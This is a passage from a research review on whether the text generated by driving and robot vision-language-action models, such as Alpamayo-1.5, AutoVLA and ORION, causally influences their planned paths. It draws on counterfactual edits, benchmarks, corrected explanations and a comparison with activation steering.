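In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text of four driving models and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. The table shows the average shift in metres and, for scale, the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION's figures come from a different dataset.

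| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning, while Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the change in meaning. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres, a large shift on a road, but deleting the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The text can influence Alpamayo-1.5, but the model plans much the same path without it, presumably because the images contain the same information.

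How well a model's text matches its actions is a poor guide to how much the text influences them. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that, of three models, ORION had the text that best matched its actions, but the text did not cause them. Alpamayo-1.5's text matched less well but had a strong causal effect. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that models with better answers to causal questions about a scene did not predict more accurate paths. This is less direct evidence, because comparing models doesn't test whether any one of them uses its text.

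Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. When Alpamayo-1.5's text mentioned a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on one dataset. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement, because a car that moves left around a parked truck on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started.

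Correcting a model's explanations can improve its driving. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a sentence in progress would turn out correct, and used it to favour better words. Alpamayo-1.5's share of correct explanations rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult clips, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. However, the researchers had chosen these clips because the uncorrected model strayed far from the recorded path, so a second attempt might have gone better anyway. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not a significant change.

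They also report more braking after the correction, but the effect per statement looks tiny. The number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed change following these statements went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If that total is the sum over all statements, the average slowdown per statement was about 3 millimetres per second before the correction and 4 after.

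Foutter and colleagues tried to train a driving model for faithfulness by rewarding it when its observations, explanation and path were consistent. They then added hazards such as fallen cyclists to 66 scenes. The new model responded appropriately in both text and path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5, but that amounts to about five scenes compared with three.

### How editing text differs from steering a feature

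A researcher who edits a sentence knows what the edit means, but one who increases a neuron's activation has to infer what the neuron represents from weights or recorded activity. The two methods also use different controls to measure how much the policy reacts to any change at all: a paraphrase for text edits, and a random edit of the same size for activation edits.

Editing text also makes it easier to stay close to the model's normal operation. Trinh and colleagues inserted text that the policy itself had written for the same image, whereas nobody knows whether the "slow" neurons ever reach an activation of 10 without intervention. Text edits can still create unusual inputs. A wrong instruction paired with correct reasoning was probably rare in training, and the insertion method also duplicated the markers around the text.

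Editing a model's written plan reveals little about the network's internal computation. The plan is an input to the step that produces the movement, so changing it is much like changing the instruction. If the robot goes to the stove because the plan contains "stove", we still don't know how the network finds the stove or plans the path. A hidden feature could also produce both the sentence and the movement, and then editing the sentence would leave the movement unchanged. Steering that feature could show that it affects both.

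For a model's written steps to count as reasoning in the sense defined above, changing one step should also change the later steps and the action. In one scene, DeepThinkVLA wrote that a drawer was closed and that it should open it, but the drawer was already open. After Karnik and colleagues applied their correction, the model wrote that the drawer was open and that it should put the bowl inside. Their method can influence every word the model writes, so the new plan may not have followed from the corrected observation alone. Over 1,509 rollouts, such corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.
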